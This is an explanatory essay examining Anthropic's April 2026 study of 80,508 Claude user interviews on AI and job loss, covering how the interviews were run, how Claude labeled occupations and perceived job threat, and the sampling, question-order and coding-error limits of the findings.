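# Anthropic's April 2026 survey of 81,000 Claude users on AI and job loss

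## What Anthropic published in April 2026

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI*, published on 22 April 2026, analyzes what users of Claude said about AI's effects on their work and productivity, and about who gains from it. Anthropic is the American company that develops and sells Claude, a language model. In December 2025 a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 of its users about what they wanted from AI and what they feared from it.

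Maxim Massenkoff, a researcher at Anthropic, led the analysis and wrote the text. His colleague and coauthor, Saffron Huang, led the interview project. They wanted to know whether people worry about losing work to AI in the same occupations where Anthropic sees Claude doing a lot of the work.

About one in five respondents voiced concern about economic displacement. Respondents in the quarter most exposed to AI mentioned a threat to their own job three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter, and people early in their careers worried much more than senior ones. The largest productivity gains came from the best-paid and the worst-paid occupations. Respondents mentioned being able to do new things somewhat more often than doing old things faster. Those who described the biggest speedups were also among the most nervous about their jobs.

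"Displacement" means losing a job, or much of its work, to AI. Massenkoff and Huang measured worry about displacement in two ways, one wide and one narrow. The one-in-five figure is the wide measure, which includes people who worried in the abstract, such as a software developer who feared that companies would use AI to replace junior staff. To compare occupations, they used the narrow measure, perceived job threat, which counts only respondents who said that AI was already replacing or substantially reducing their own role, or soon would.

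### The Anthropic Economic Index

The study grew out of the Anthropic Economic Index, a recurring report on which work tasks people use Claude for. Anthropic launched the Index on 10 February 2025 and did not initially include people's opinions in it (Anthropic, 2025). The Index borrows from labour economics the idea that a job is a bundle of tasks, and that a new technology may take over some of them and leave the rest alone. Anthropic therefore counts tasks first and looks at occupations afterwards.

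Anthropic took its list of tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of some 20,000 tasks sorted by occupation. A program called Clio matches each sampled conversation with Claude to the O*NET task that fits it best, without human researchers seeing the conversation. For example, a conversation about why a program keeps crashing counts towards a debugging task, and through it towards the software occupations. Anthropic said in its announcement that the first sample contained about one million conversations, while *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Troy, 2025), the research paper behind the launch, reported more than four million.

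In the first results, computer and mathematical work made up 37.2% of the conversations, though only 3.4% of US workers hold such jobs. People used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in roughly 36% of occupations, and for at least three quarters of the tasks in about 4%. Anthropic also split the use into augmentation (57%), where a person works on a task with Claude, and automation (43%), where the person hands the task over.

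For the fourth edition, published in January 2026, Anthropic used conversations from November 2025 and added measures such as whether a conversation was for work, study or private life. The fifth edition came out on 24 March 2026, a month before the study of the interviews. It covered one million conversations from a single week in February, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

This usage data did not show what people thought of AI. At the launch, Anthropic had presented it as a strength that it could measure use directly instead of surveying people. But the same announcement acknowledged that the company could not be sure whether a request for writing advice came from someone at work or someone writing a novel in their spare time. It also could not see what happened to the output. A user might have Claude write a whole memo, which Clio would classify as automation, and then spend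 an hour rewriting it, which is closer to augmentation.

By December 2025 the company had changed its position. When Anthropic (2025) introduced its interviewing tool that month, it said that its logs covered only the chats themselves. It had to ask people how they used Claude's answers afterwards, how they felt about them and what part they expected AI to play in their future. Anthropic (2026) pointed out that official labour statistics, such as employment rates, wages and layoffs, don't measure what workers expect either, because they record what has already happened, often after a long delay.

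Self-reports can differ from usage logs, so it was not certain that people's worry about AI would match their use of it. In an early test, Anthropic tried the tool on 1,250 professionals, and 65% of them described AI's main role in their work as augmentation. The Index figures of the time were close to even, with 47% augmentation and 49% automation. The comparison is loose, because the professionals came from crowdworking sites and may have used other companies' AI as well. They may also have edited more than the logs show, or liked to think of themselves as more involved than they were.

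### From the December interviews to the April study

Anthropic announced its interviewing tool, Anthropic Interviewer, on 4 December 2025 and opened the interviews to the public that day for one week. Anyone with a personal Claude account more than two weeks old could take part. Anthropic Interviewer is Claude with instructions to hold a research interview. It asks a set list of questions and adapts its follow-ups to the answers.

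Anthropic's first report on the results, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, appeared on 18 March 2026. Huang led that report too. It covered everything the respondents had brought up, from medical diagnoses to loneliness, and they came from 159 countries and spoke 70 languages. Concerns about jobs and the economy, a category that includes wages and inequality as well as displacement, came up among 22.3% of respondents. Only unreliable answers from AI worried more people (26.7%). Of all the concerns, jobs and the economy best predicted a respondent's overall attitude to AI.

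Five weeks later, Anthropic published the economic analysis, for which Massenkoff used the same 80,508 interviews. The March report had already sorted respondents by line of work where they mentioned one. For the April study, Claude also judged details such as respondents' career stage and how much more productive they said AI had made them.

Also on 22 April, Anthropic announced the Anthropic Economic Index Survey and called the new study its companion. The survey uses the same interviewing tool, but each month it invites a small random selection of users and asks them directly about work: which tasks they hand over, what they notice in hiring, and what they expect in a year's time. The first results came out in June 2026.

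Anthropic published the results in April 2026, but the answers date from December 2025. The April post calls the survey "recent" without giving the month, which is in the companion announcement. This makes it easy to mistake the one-in-five figure for a measure of opinion in spring 2026.

Respondents had roughly Claude Sonnet 4.5 in mind, since most of the conversations in the Index's November 2025 sample, taken just before the interviews, were with that model. By the following June, Anthropic (2026) was describing a different pattern of use. A year earlier most people had chatted with Claude, but now its sessions increasingly consisted of long jobs that it carried out with little supervision. We cannot tell from the December interviews whether this change made people more or less worried. We also cannot tell whether worry was rising at the time, because Anthropic had asked its users these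 questions only once.

### Three kinds of evidence from one company

The April study combines interviews, labels assigned by Claude, and usage logs. Claude acted as a classifier, a program that reads a text and assigns it a label. It inferred each respondent's occupation from the interview, so someone who mentioned teaching at a primary school would be labeled an elementary school teacher. It also judged whether anything the respondent said amounted to a threat to their own job. Massenkoff then looked up the occupation's observed exposure, an estimate based on usage logs of how much of an occupation's work AI is seen doing. He had built that measure with another colleague, Peter McCrory, and Anthropic counts a job as more exposed when people hand whole tasks to Claude. This let him compare the share of worried people in each occupation with that occupation's exposure.

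The exposure figure describes elementary school teachers as a group, so a teacher who has Claude draft every lesson plan gets the same figure as one who opened it twice last autumn. When Massenkoff and Huang write that worry tracks use, they mean use across an occupation.

Anthropic, which sells Claude, produced all three kinds of evidence. The respondents are its customers, and Claude conducted the interviews and interpreted them. The logs record only what people do with Claude.

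Anthropic has an advantage that no outside researcher could match, at least for now, because hardly anyone else can compare tens of thousands of interviews with logs of the product the interviews are about. In March 2026, it gathered its economic and social research into the Anthropic Institute, under co-founder Jack Clark. The company says the institute has access to information that only the builders of the most advanced AI systems have.

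The drawback is that Claude's mistakes may be correlated. If Claude has absorbed the common belief that programmers are in danger and teachers are safe, it might read an ambiguous remark as a threat when a programmer makes it and as grumbling when a teacher does. That alone would create some link between worry and exposure. This is only a possibility, but more interviews of the same kind would not rule it out.

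Then there is the commercial interest. Anthropic said openly in December that it wanted feedback partly to build better products, and its privacy page for the December sessions allows it to use the answers to improve its models and services. A company has an obvious reason to report that its customers feel more productive. It has less reason to report that they fear for their livelihoods, and on those grounds the worry finding may deserve a bit more trust than the productivity finding. (Only a bit. "Our product is good enough to take your job" is also a kind of advertisement.)

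Outsiders can check parts of the work. Anthropic releases datasets from the Index, and it published the transcripts of the 1,250 test interviews with the participants' consent. The March report came with a "Quote Wall" of selected responses. Massenkoff and Huang acknowledge that the respondents were users of personal accounts who chose to answer, and that the interviewer did not ask directly about many of the things they measured. They say the findings need to be confirmed in structured surveys that ask about those things directly.

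### Percentage points, and what a correlation leaves open

The April study reports many of its results as differences between percentages, measured in percentage points, which are easy to misread. If 5% of one group and 15% of another worry, the gap is 10 percentage points, although worry is three times as common in the second group. A ratio doesn't show how high the percentages are, since 6% is also three times 2%, but the gap is only 4 points.

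Anthropic reported the study's main result in two ways. The first is that respondents in the most exposed quarter perceived a threat to their jobs three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. The second is that perceived job threat was 1.3 percentage points higher for every 10 percentage points of additional exposure. At that rate, an occupation with 30 points more exposure than another would be expected to have about 4 more people in every hundred reporting a threat to their job. That sounds much less dramatic than "three times as often", although both describe the same data.

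Massenkoff and Huang compared different occupations at one moment and found a correlation in which perceived threat tended to be higher where exposure was higher. When they write that threat "increased" with exposure, they mean this difference between occupations, not a change over time. They suggest that people are broadly aware of how far AI has spread and what it might do. That guess may well be right, since someone who watches Claude do her tasks has reason to wonder about her job, but several other explanations would fit the same data.

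The kind of work people do could affect both how much they use Claude and how much they worry about their jobs. Programming happens on a screen, in text, and a programmer can quickly test whether the result runs. That makes Claude easy to use for programming, and it may also be why so many people predict trouble for programmers. A programmer could pick up the worry from the news even if Claude hadn't changed his own work. A hiring slump with unrelated causes would also make him anxious, and might push him towards any tool that helped him keep up.

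Worry could instead come first, if enough people in an occupation use AI more because they fear losing work. In the test interviews, one artist expected to have to keep using generative AI, and even to start selling its output, just to stay in the market.

The low worry in occupations where few people have any use for Claude may also reflect who signed up. Users in those occupations may be hobbyists and enthusiasts, who may be less inclined than their colleagues to see Claude as a threat.

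To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to follow the same people as AI spreads through their work, or find a case where chance decided who got access to it. The December interviews provide neither kind of evidence. Results from the monthly survey in June 2026 give a reason for caution. When Anthropic linked answers to each person's use of Claude, those who delegated the most to it were the most optimistic about their pay and job security.

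## How the 80,508 interviews were done

Each interview was a text chat between one user and Anthropic Interviewer inside the Claude app. Anthropic quoted the main questions in its March report, and a few participants posted their whole conversations online. A software developer posted *anthropic research subject #80,508* on a blog, a visual-effects artist posted *Interview with Claude* (2025), and *My interview with the Claude AI Interviewer* is on austegard.com. All three transcripts have the same questions in the same order, so they are good evidence of what Anthropic asked, but three people who chose to publish can't show what respondents typically said.

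### One interview from start to finish

On 9 December 2025 the developer saw a pop-up in the Claude desktop app offering a conversation about "Your vision for the future of AI". In its opening message, Anthropic Interviewer introduced itself as an AI, said the conversation would take 10 to 15 minutes and suggested dictating instead of typing. It asked people not to share health details or other private information. It said it would ask about the person's vision for AI in their life, times when AI had or hadn't helped, and any concerns, but it did not mention jobs.

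The first question was what the person had last used a chatbot for. The developer had been writing code for the startup where they worked, and the artist had been trying to find out why some privacy software had broken the wifi. The next question, the "magic wand" question, was what the person would choose if AI could help with anything in their life. The developer wanted to hand over the small chores that pile up around side projects. The artist wanted an assistant that would keep the calendar and buy the groceries.

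Anthropic Interviewer then asked what larger hope lay behind the wish, wording the question to fit the person's answer. Anthropic considers this step important. Many people first talked about productivity and said they wanted, for example, more time with their families only when asked what productivity would make possible.

About halfway through, Anthropic Interviewer asked for a time when AI had felt like a step towards that vision. The artist described forgetting to start a render (the slow computation that produces finished images) and starting it by phone from a plane, but didn't mention AI. When Anthropic Interviewer asked what part AI had played, the artist realized they had left out that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had found the right file and started the job. A questionnaire with a text box would have collected only the first answer.

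The conversation turned to fears only after this. Anthropic Interviewer asked whether AI might be developed or deployed in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value", and why that would matter. It then returned to one of the person's earlier remarks, offering to stop there if they preferred. After summarizing the conversation and thanking them, it asked whether they wanted to add anything. To the developer, the interview felt no different from an ordinary chat with Claude.

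None of the scripted questions in these transcripts asked what people did for a living, whether they felt secure in their jobs, or whether AI had made them more productive. The April study's results on all three depend on what people happened to say while answering other questions, and the three participants differed a lot in what they mentioned.

The artist brought up job loss in reply to the question about fears. Small projects that used to pay the bills had stopped coming in because clients could now get basic work from video generators, and the artist was planning to leave the trade. Anthropic Interviewer then asked why replacement felt wrong apart from the money and, later, what role the artist saw for themselves in future. The threat to the respondent's own job is easy to identify in the transcript.

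The blogger at austegard.com first answered the same question with ideas for giving AI a better memory. When Anthropic Interviewer asked again, the blogger complained about censorship, flattery and commercialism in other companies' models. The blogger mentioned job displacement only in the last answer, predicting enormous economic consequences and saying that Claude could help retrain the people affected. Anthropic Interviewer then ended the conversation without asking whether the blogger's own job was at risk, and the blogger never said what that job was.

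The developer's interview is the most awkward one for a study of job worry. People use Claude most in software, so it is especially important to know whether this person feared for their job. They said in passing that some people want autonomous systems to take over large parts of the economy, and that they did not want this themselves. Anthropic Interviewer acknowledged "broader concerns" and went back to an earlier remark about writing prompts. The transcript doesn't show whether the developer was calm or quite worried about their own prospects. In a count of people who mention a threat to their job, a respondent like this looks the same as one who feels perfectly safe.

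Anthropic told participants that Claude might draw on their earlier chats during the interview if they had switched on Memory, a feature that carries information over between chats. This could have steered some follow-up questions towards a person's work and others away from it.

### Who took part

Anthropic wrote in March that it had invited everyone with a Claude.ai account, although its two-week rule excluded the newest accounts. By Anthropic's rounded figures, 23,000 respondents came from North America, 15,000 from Western Europe and 10,000 from East Asia, together about 60% of the sample. Another 9,000 came from Southern and Eastern Europe and 8,000 from Latin America and the Caribbean. South Asia, which has about a quarter of the world's people, accounted for 5,000, and Sub-Saharan Africa for 2,000.

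Anthropic believes this to be the largest and most multilingual qualitative study ever conducted. The largest earlier ones it could find were the USC Shoah Foundation's archive of testimony and the World Bank's "Voices of the Poor" project, each with about 60,000 participants. (An archived testimony can run for hours, so the comparison is one of headcount.)

Anthropic did not give a response rate in the main text of either report. It also did not say how many people saw the pop-up, or how many started the interview without finishing it. Claude had millions of users at the time, so the share who took part was probably small.

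Respondents chose whether to take part, which matters more than the size of the sample. If 20% of a random sample of 80,508 users had voiced a worry, the margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 80,508)), but this formula doesn't account for self-selection. In a hypothetical case, 15% of all users worry about displacement, and 3% of the worried users accept the invitation, compared with 2% of the others. Out of every 10,000 users, 45 worried people and 170 others would then give an interview, so 21% of respondents would be worried. If the two acceptance rates were swapped, the figure would be below 11%, and interviewing ten times as many people at the same rates would not change either result.

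It's hard to tell which way self-selection skewed the results. People with a grievance have a reason to talk, and the visual-effects artist clearly wanted Anthropic to hear about it, but people also have to like Claude fairly well to spend 15 minutes telling it about their hopes. Anthropic points out that its respondents were active users who had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. People who had tried AI and quit because they disliked it, or who had never used it because they feared what it would do to their trade, did not see the pop-up.

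Anthropic also did not offer the interviews on Claude for Work, the version for organizations, or on the API, through which other companies build Claude into their own software. An insurance clerk who used Claude only through an employer's account could not take part. The study therefore underrepresents people at firms that have bought AI for their staff, where managers may be deciding how many staff they still need.

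Freelancers, founders and people with side projects probably make up more of the sample than they do of the workforce. In the March analysis, 47% of independent workers described real economic gains from AI, compared with 14% of employees of institutions. Massenkoff and Huang at Anthropic acknowledge that users of personal accounts may be more likely to see the benefits of AI as going to themselves. It is less clear whether these users worry more or less about losing work, because a freelancer can lose a client suddenly, as the artist did, but has no boss who might replace the whole department.

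### Asking about hopes first

Respondents spent the first half of the interview describing what they wanted from AI and when it had helped, before reaching the question about their fears. Anthropic acknowledges that this order may have led people to dwell on the positives and on tensions between their hopes and fears. Respondents may also have put in less effort towards the end. Anthropic left out those who did not answer the question about fears.

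The wording may have mattered as much as the order. Respondents had to say what would go against the vision they had just described. Someone who has wished for a perfect household organizer is likely to think of privacy, or of an assistant that books the wrong flight. The blogger wanted a "co-brain" and worried about co-brains with bad characters. Respondents also had to think about how AI might be *developed*, which drew attention to the conduct of AI companies rather than to what might happen at their own workplace next year.

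A strong enough worry could still come up. The artist had wished for a personal assistant but answered the question about fears by describing lost income. Milder worries are more likely to have gone unmentioned. Respondents voiced 2.3 distinct concerns on average, and Anthropic reported 13 main categories, from unreliable answers to human extinction, so most people must have left out things they would have called worrying if asked about them.

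Anthropic has a reasonable argument that the pairing of hopes and fears is not just a product of the interview script. People who mentioned a benefit, such as emotional support, were 1.6 to 3.0 times as likely as others to mention the matching harm, such as emotional dependence, depending on the pair. If the structure of the interview had caused this, the effect should have been about equally strong for every pair. But this doesn't show how many more people would have mentioned their jobs if the conversation had begun with fears. Anthropic could have found out by reversing the order for a random half of the respondents, but it asked everyone about hopes first.

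### The test on 1,250 professionals

Anthropic had recruited the 1,250 professionals for its early test through crowdworking sites, but none of them did crowdwork as their main occupation. A thousand came from the general workforce, most commonly from education (17%), computing and mathematics (16%), and arts and media (14%). Another 125 were scientists from more than 50 disciplines, and 125 were creative professionals, nearly half of them writers.

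For this test, Anthropic gave Claude a research goal for each group, its hypotheses about them, and advice on good interviewing. Claude drafted the questions and a conversation plan, human researchers edited them, and Claude then held the interviews. Afterwards, a researcher worked through the transcripts with Claude, while a separate AI program grouped the answers into themes and counted them.

The test differed from the public interviews in two ways that matter for the April study. The professionals also filled in a questionnaire about their occupation and use of AI, whereas Anthropic later had to infer the public's occupations. The test interviews were also about work, and their stated goal for the general workforce was to understand how people fit AI into their jobs.

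In that setting, 55% of the general workforce expressed anxiety about AI's impact on their future, and 41% said they felt secure. In the public interviews, about a fifth of respondents voiced concern about displacement. The two groups were different people, and "anxiety about AI's impact on their future" may cover more than job loss, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the questions. But the subject of the interview probably contributed, because people who spend ten minutes talking about their work have many more chances to say they are worried about it. The one-in-five figure is best read as the share who raised the subject, and the share who would say yes if asked was probably higher.

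In the test, 97.6% of participants rated their satisfaction with being interviewed by Claude at 5 or more on a scale from 1 to 7, and about half gave it a 7. The share who felt that the conversation had captured their thoughts well was 97%, and all but 11 of the 1,250 participants would recommend the format to others.

These very high ratings matter because a tool that bored or annoyed people would get short, careless answers. But a pleasant conversation can still leave out important information. The developer enjoyed theirs enough to keep a copy, but never said in it whether they feared for their job. The ratings don't show whether people were frank, whether a human interviewer would have heard something different, or whether Claude labeled the answers correctly afterwards. They also come from crowdworkers, who are used to doing online tasks for pay and may rate them more kindly than most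 people would. And the conversations they rated were about their work, with different questions from those the public got.

### The objection from qualitative researchers

Some qualitative researchers objected to Anthropic's claim to have done the largest qualitative study ever. Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) argue in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions* that an AI interviewer can collect qualitative data but cannot carry out qualitative inquiry. They define qualitative data as text, images, recordings and anything else that isn't a number, and qualitative inquiry as finding out what people's experiences mean to them, which they think takes another human. Kelley Cotter also said in Penn State's *IST researchers discuss AI interviewers on The Conversation* that Anthropic seemed to "misunderstand (or misconstrue)" what qualitative research is.

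Human interviewers are more flexible than AI interviewers. They notice tone and demeanour as well as words, and may drop or change planned questions as the conversation goes on. An AI interviewer works from instructions written beforehand. It also lacks what qualitative researchers call positionality, which is how a researcher's background and life relate to those of the people being studied. An interviewer's background affects what people are willing to say. Someone who grew up poor, for example, may talk about debt more easily with an interviewer who did too.

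Good researchers also practise reflexivity, which means examining how their own assumptions shape the work and telling readers about it. Cotter and her coauthors are professors or train alongside them, so when they interview students, they consider what a student might hold back from a professor. They argue that Claude cannot examine itself in this way, and that it cannot feel the empathy that helps an interviewer know when to stop pressing and makes a researcher take care to represent people fairly.

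Anthropic justifies using Claude as the interviewer by the scale it allows. Researchers have usually had to choose between talking to a few people at length and putting fixed questions to many, and Anthropic says that its tool bridges this tradeoff between "depth and volume". At 10 to 15 minutes each, 80,508 interviews come to between 13,000 and 20,000 hours of conversation. Finishing them in one week would have taken about 340 to 500 full-time human interviewers who between them spoke 70 languages. The realistic alternatives to Claude were a questionnaire or a few hundred interviews in a handful of countries, and neither would have let Massenkoff and Huang compare occupations on the basis of people's own words.

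A large number of interviews doesn't help if the interviews are poor, and Anthropic did not compare Claude with human interviewers. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with a different model in *Can AI interview?*. They randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either an AI or a trained but non-expert human. Both used the same guide to ask about times when the students had needed help with their studies. The AI was a small model that ran on the researchers' own machines and was far weaker than Claude.

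The interviews took about as long in both groups, with medians of 28.9 and 28.3 minutes. But the AI took 3 seconds to ask its next question and the humans took 39, so the AI asked 31 questions on average and the humans 14. Seven of the 20 AI interviews reached the researchers' limit of 44 questions, so that limit partly determined the AI's average. Students wrote about 65% more text for the AI in total. Answers were almost always on topic in both groups. On a five-point scale for concrete detail, the humans drew slightly more detailed answers, 3.8 against 3.6. That gap could easily be chance, though with so few students Guven and colleagues could not rule out a human advantage of up to 0.7 points.

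The humans had a clearer advantage in getting questions answered. Five of the 20 students who talked to the AI skipped at least one question, while none of the 21 who talked to a person did. Perhaps it is easier to ignore a machine, or perhaps the AI asked too many questions. The study doesn't support replacing expert interviewers, who might have done much better, especially face to face. But it does suggest that in a short typed chat an ordinary research assistant would not have learned much more from people than an AI did.

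I think Cotter and her coauthors are right about inquiry, as they define it. Nobody entered the artist's world in those 15 minutes. But the April study has a narrower aim, which is to count how many people in each occupation mention a threat to their job. For that, some of what the critics object to is harmless, or even useful, because a researcher comparing artists with accountants needs to ask both the same things. An interviewer who followed each conversation wherever it led would understand the artist better but have a worse basis for the comparison.

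Their point about what people are willing to say does apply to counting. Respondents knew that they were talking to the product they were being asked about, and that its maker would read the answers. Anthropic listed this as a limitation of its test, and added that a text-only interviewer can't hear tone of voice. The artist told Anthropic that it didn't know everything, but others may have held back. If people in all occupations held back equally, the measured level of worry would be too low overall, but the comparison between occupations would still be valid. If programmers are more comfortable complaining to Claude than nurses are, the comparison would be skewed too.

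The most serious problem for the count is that Anthropic did not say what instructions or hypotheses it gave the tool for its follow-up questions. Cotter and colleagues mention this only briefly. In the earlier test, Anthropic had put its hypotheses about each group into the instructions. If Claude tended to ask programmers about being replaced and teachers about their pupils, whether or not it was instructed to, more programmers would talk about losing their jobs even if the two groups were equally worried. Claude asked the artist several questions about replacement and the blogger none. This is no sign of bias, because the two had said very different things, but it shows how much the follow-ups can vary.

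Outside researchers could look for such a pattern if they had the transcripts, but Anthropic has good reason to be careful with them. After it published the transcripts from the 1,250-person test, Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used ordinary AI models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific scientific works. In some cases that was enough to identify the person. Anthropic could do the check itself without releasing any interviews, by counting for each occupation how often Anthropic Interviewer was the first to bring up jobs.

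## How Claude turned the interviews into numbers

When the interviews closed in December 2025, Anthropic had 80,508 conversations and no questionnaire recording details such as occupation, seniority or worry about work. Anthropic had Claude read the transcripts. At five minutes each, reading them all would have taken one person about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time work.

Social scientists call this "coding." They usually write a codebook that defines each label, and research assistants apply it to each text. For a Claude-powered classifier, the prompt serves as the codebook. It specifies what Claude should look for and which labels it may give. Claude reads one interview at a time and returns a label, and a program adds up the labels. The wording of a prompt can matter a lot. When Claude rated how productive people said AI had made them, nearly all the scores on the original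 scale were 6s and 7s, so Anthropic used a different scale.

Anthropic put example prompts in an appendix to the PDF version of the April report. The main text gives short definitions and some of the clues used to assign the labels.

### Occupation, career stage and job threat

Anthropic inferred respondents' occupations from their answers to the opening question, which asked what they had last used a chatbot for, and from any hints in later answers. These clues were uneven in the three published transcripts. The developer had just been writing code for a startup, so the first answer was enough. The visual-effects artist had been trying to fix the wifi, which might suggest a network technician, and the real job is clear only from later answers. The third participant never named an occupation.

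People may use AI for things that have little to do with their jobs. The April report mentions a landscaper who was building a music application and a delivery driver who was starting an e-commerce business. Claude evidently identified their day jobs, but it could easily mistake a landscaper who talked only about the application for a software developer. Hobbyists like this have no programming job to lose, so counting them as programmers would make programmers seem less worried about job loss than they are.

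The respondents whose occupation Claude could infer may also be more worried than the rest, because people who worry about their job are more likely to mention it. An illustrator who complains that AI is taking her commissions reveals her occupation along with her worry, but a contented illustrator who talks about meal plans doesn't reveal hers, so she is left out of any comparison between occupations.

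A summary of the April report, published on Fabio Giglietto's website, says that Anthropic also ran a check limited to respondents who had explicitly stated their occupation, about 11% of the total, or roughly 9,000 people. The summary doesn't give the result, and the main text of the report doesn't mention the check. If the 11% is right, most of the occupations in the study were inferred from context.

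Claude could infer career stage for only about half of the respondents. It placed several in the early-career group because they had used Claude for homework, and many others in the senior group because they ran their own businesses and made hiring decisions. These guesses are sensible but can be wrong, since a 45-year-old nurse taking an evening course also has homework, and a 23-year-old founder may already be hiring.

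To measure perceived job threat, Anthropic had Claude find and interpret direct quotes in which respondents indicated that AI put their own role at risk, now or in the near term. Requiring a quote is a good precaution because Claude has to base the label on something the person said. Claude still has to decide whose job the person meant and how soon they thought it was at risk.

Some quotes in Anthropic's reports are so hard to classify that two careful human coders could disagree about them. A software engineer was "24/7 concerned" about losing the job to AI "eventually", but it's unclear whether that means the near term. A market researcher said that AI "may replace my work" in the future, which is even vaguer. In the March report, a writer said that an old employer had replaced them with an AI, but that doesn't show whether AI threatens the writer's current role.

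Other cases are easier. One software developer complained that project managers had started handing out harder tickets since AI arrived. This complaint is about workload and doesn't suggest that the job will disappear.

### Four measures of worry

Anthropic's two reports contain four measures of economic worry, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

| Result | What it counts | Out of whom |
|---|---|---|
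| 22.3% (March) | Any concern about jobs, wages, inequality or the economy, in answer to the question about fears | Respondents, possibly only those who answered that question |
| 18% (March) | Economic displacement raised as a harm anywhere in the interview: 4% had seen it, 14% expected it | Respondents |
| "One fifth" (April) | Concern about economic displacement, including displacement of other people | Respondents |
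| Perceived job threat (April), with no overall figure in the main text | AI already replacing or substantially reducing the respondent's own role, or likely to do so soon | Respondents in each occupation or career stage, as inferred by Claude |

The 22.3% figure is the broadest and would include someone who expected AI to make the rich richer but didn't fear unemployment. Anthropic let Claude assign several concerns to one interview, so the same person could also count under unreliability or loss of autonomy.

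For the 18% figure, Claude checked the whole interview for substantial discussion of displacement and separated experience from expectation. The 4% who had "seen" displacement, about 3,200 people, had not all lost work themselves, because Anthropic counted firsthand observation as experience, though not news reports. This group would include a designer who watched a colleague lose her job to AI, as well as the technical support specialist whose company had laid them off to replace them with an AI system.

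The April report's "one fifth" is close to both 18% and 22.3%, and it's unclear from the main text whether Anthropic reused one of the March labels or made a new one. The report also doesn't clearly separate this wide measure from the narrow one. One chart is titled "Concern about economic displacement by career stage" but plots perceived job threat.

The denominators are not entirely clear either. Anthropic says it filtered out people who didn't answer the question about fears, but not whether it did so for every result. *What do you want from AI?*, an essay in the newsletter Hybrid Horizons, cites the March report's appendix for the share of answers that were substantive, which was 88.1% for the fears question and 97.6% for the "magic wand" question. If the 22.3% covers only people who gave a substantive answer about fears, it amounts to 19.6% of all respondents.

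The interviews left out of the final sample are a bigger source of uncertainty. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic’s 81,000-User Survey Finds AI Users Chase Productivity*, a short news digest, Anthropic used Claude to filter 112,846 responses down to the 80,508, which would mean it removed 29% of them. Many may have been empty or broken off after one line, and leaving those out is reasonable. But people who had little to say about their fears may also have been more likely to drop out. If none of the removed respondents had a concern about jobs or the economy, the share with such a concern would fall from 22.3% to about 16% of all who responded.

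The wide and narrow measures also seem to differ on who worries. In March, Anthropic found that worry about displacement was "spread fairly evenly across job categories". In April, it found that perceived job threat rose with observed exposure. Both can be true, since a teacher may feel secure in her own job and still worry about what work her pupils will find. The March categories were also broader than the April occupations, and a broad category can hide differences between occupations.

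The even spread in March is weak evidence that Claude did not label programmers as more worried regardless of what they said, since that bias should have raised their results on the wide measure too. But the narrow measure requires more judgment about whose job is at risk and when, so Claude's expectations about an occupation could influence those labels more.

### People who said nothing about their jobs

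Since the interview script had no question about job security, respondents were counted as worried only if they brought up the worry themselves. A perfect classifier would label 20% of respondents as worried if 60% were worried and a third of them mentioned it, but also if only 20% were worried and all of them mentioned it.

People voice much more worry about job loss when asked directly. In a separate study, Anthropic asked Americans about possible harms from AI, and 64% were at least "somewhat worried" about job loss. That study covered Americans rather than Claude users around the world, and choosing "somewhat worried" takes less conviction than raising the subject unasked. So we can't use the gap between 64% and one fifth to work out how many of the respondents who didn't mention job loss were worried about it, but we shouldn't assume that none of them were.

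Anthropic handled missing information differently for different measures. For career stage, it left out the half of respondents whose stage it couldn't infer. When it reported who benefits from AI, it used only the quarter of interviews that indicated this, and it noted that 42% of respondents gave no clear indication about their productivity. But it calculated perceived job threat as a percentage of all respondents in an occupation, including those who never mentioned their job prospects. A third category for "didn't say" would have shown how many people each percentage is based on.

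Unmentioned fears can also distort the comparison between occupations. Suppose 30% of teachers and 30% of software engineers fear for their jobs. Half of the worried engineers mention it, because they have been talking about their work since the first question, but only a sixth of the worried teachers do, because most of them talk about recipes or their children's homework instead. The study would then find job threat among 15% of engineers and 5% of teachers, even if Claude labeled every transcript correctly.

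### What coding errors could do

Claude will also have made mistakes. Suppose 10% of teachers and 10% of engineers say in their interviews that AI threatens their own job, and Claude catches 90% of them in both groups. Suppose it also wrongly flags 2% of the other teachers but 8% of the other engineers, perhaps because it is more likely to count a vague remark about the future when an engineer makes it.

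Out of 1,000 teachers, the classifier correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 18 (2% of 900), so measured worry is 10.8%. Out of 1,000 engineers, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 72, so measured worry is 16.2%. Measured worry is 50% higher among engineers than teachers entirely because of the classifier's errors.

The same errors distort the results more when real worry is rare. If only 3% of each group had voiced worry, the classifier would flag 4.6% of teachers and 10.5% of engineers, more than twice the share. Most of the flagged engineers would not have voiced any worry.

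Coding error may well explain part of the threefold difference that Anthropic reported between the most and least exposed quarters of respondents, but it would have to be large and uneven between the two groups to explain all of it. If 10% of each group were truly worried, the classifier would have to wrongly flag about 26% of the unworried engineers as worried, which is hard to believe of a capable model with a reasonable prompt. If worry were rarer, a smaller bias would be enough.

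Errors that are equally common in both groups would instead shrink the gap between them. Suppose 5% of teachers and 15% of engineers really voiced worry about job loss, and in both occupations the classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would report 9.3% and 17.8%, so a threefold difference would look less than twofold. Mixing up people's occupations at random would also tend to shrink the gap. If Claude's mistakes were mostly of these kinds, the true link between exposure and voiced worry is stronger than the one Anthropic found.

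Researchers can undo such errors if they know how common they are in each group:

true share = (measured share − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

For the teachers in the first example, this gives (10.8 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2), or 10%. For the engineers it gives (16.2 − 8) ÷ (90 − 8), which is also 10%. But Anthropic would need to estimate the rates separately for each occupation, which requires someone to read a sample of the interviews.

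### Checks against human coders

Neither report's main text says how often Claude's labels agreed with those of human coders. Anthropic's general description of Anthropic Interviewer says that researchers work with the tool throughout the analysis to validate and interpret the findings, but it gives no error rate. The March report describes a manual review to remove identifying details from the quotes chosen for publication.

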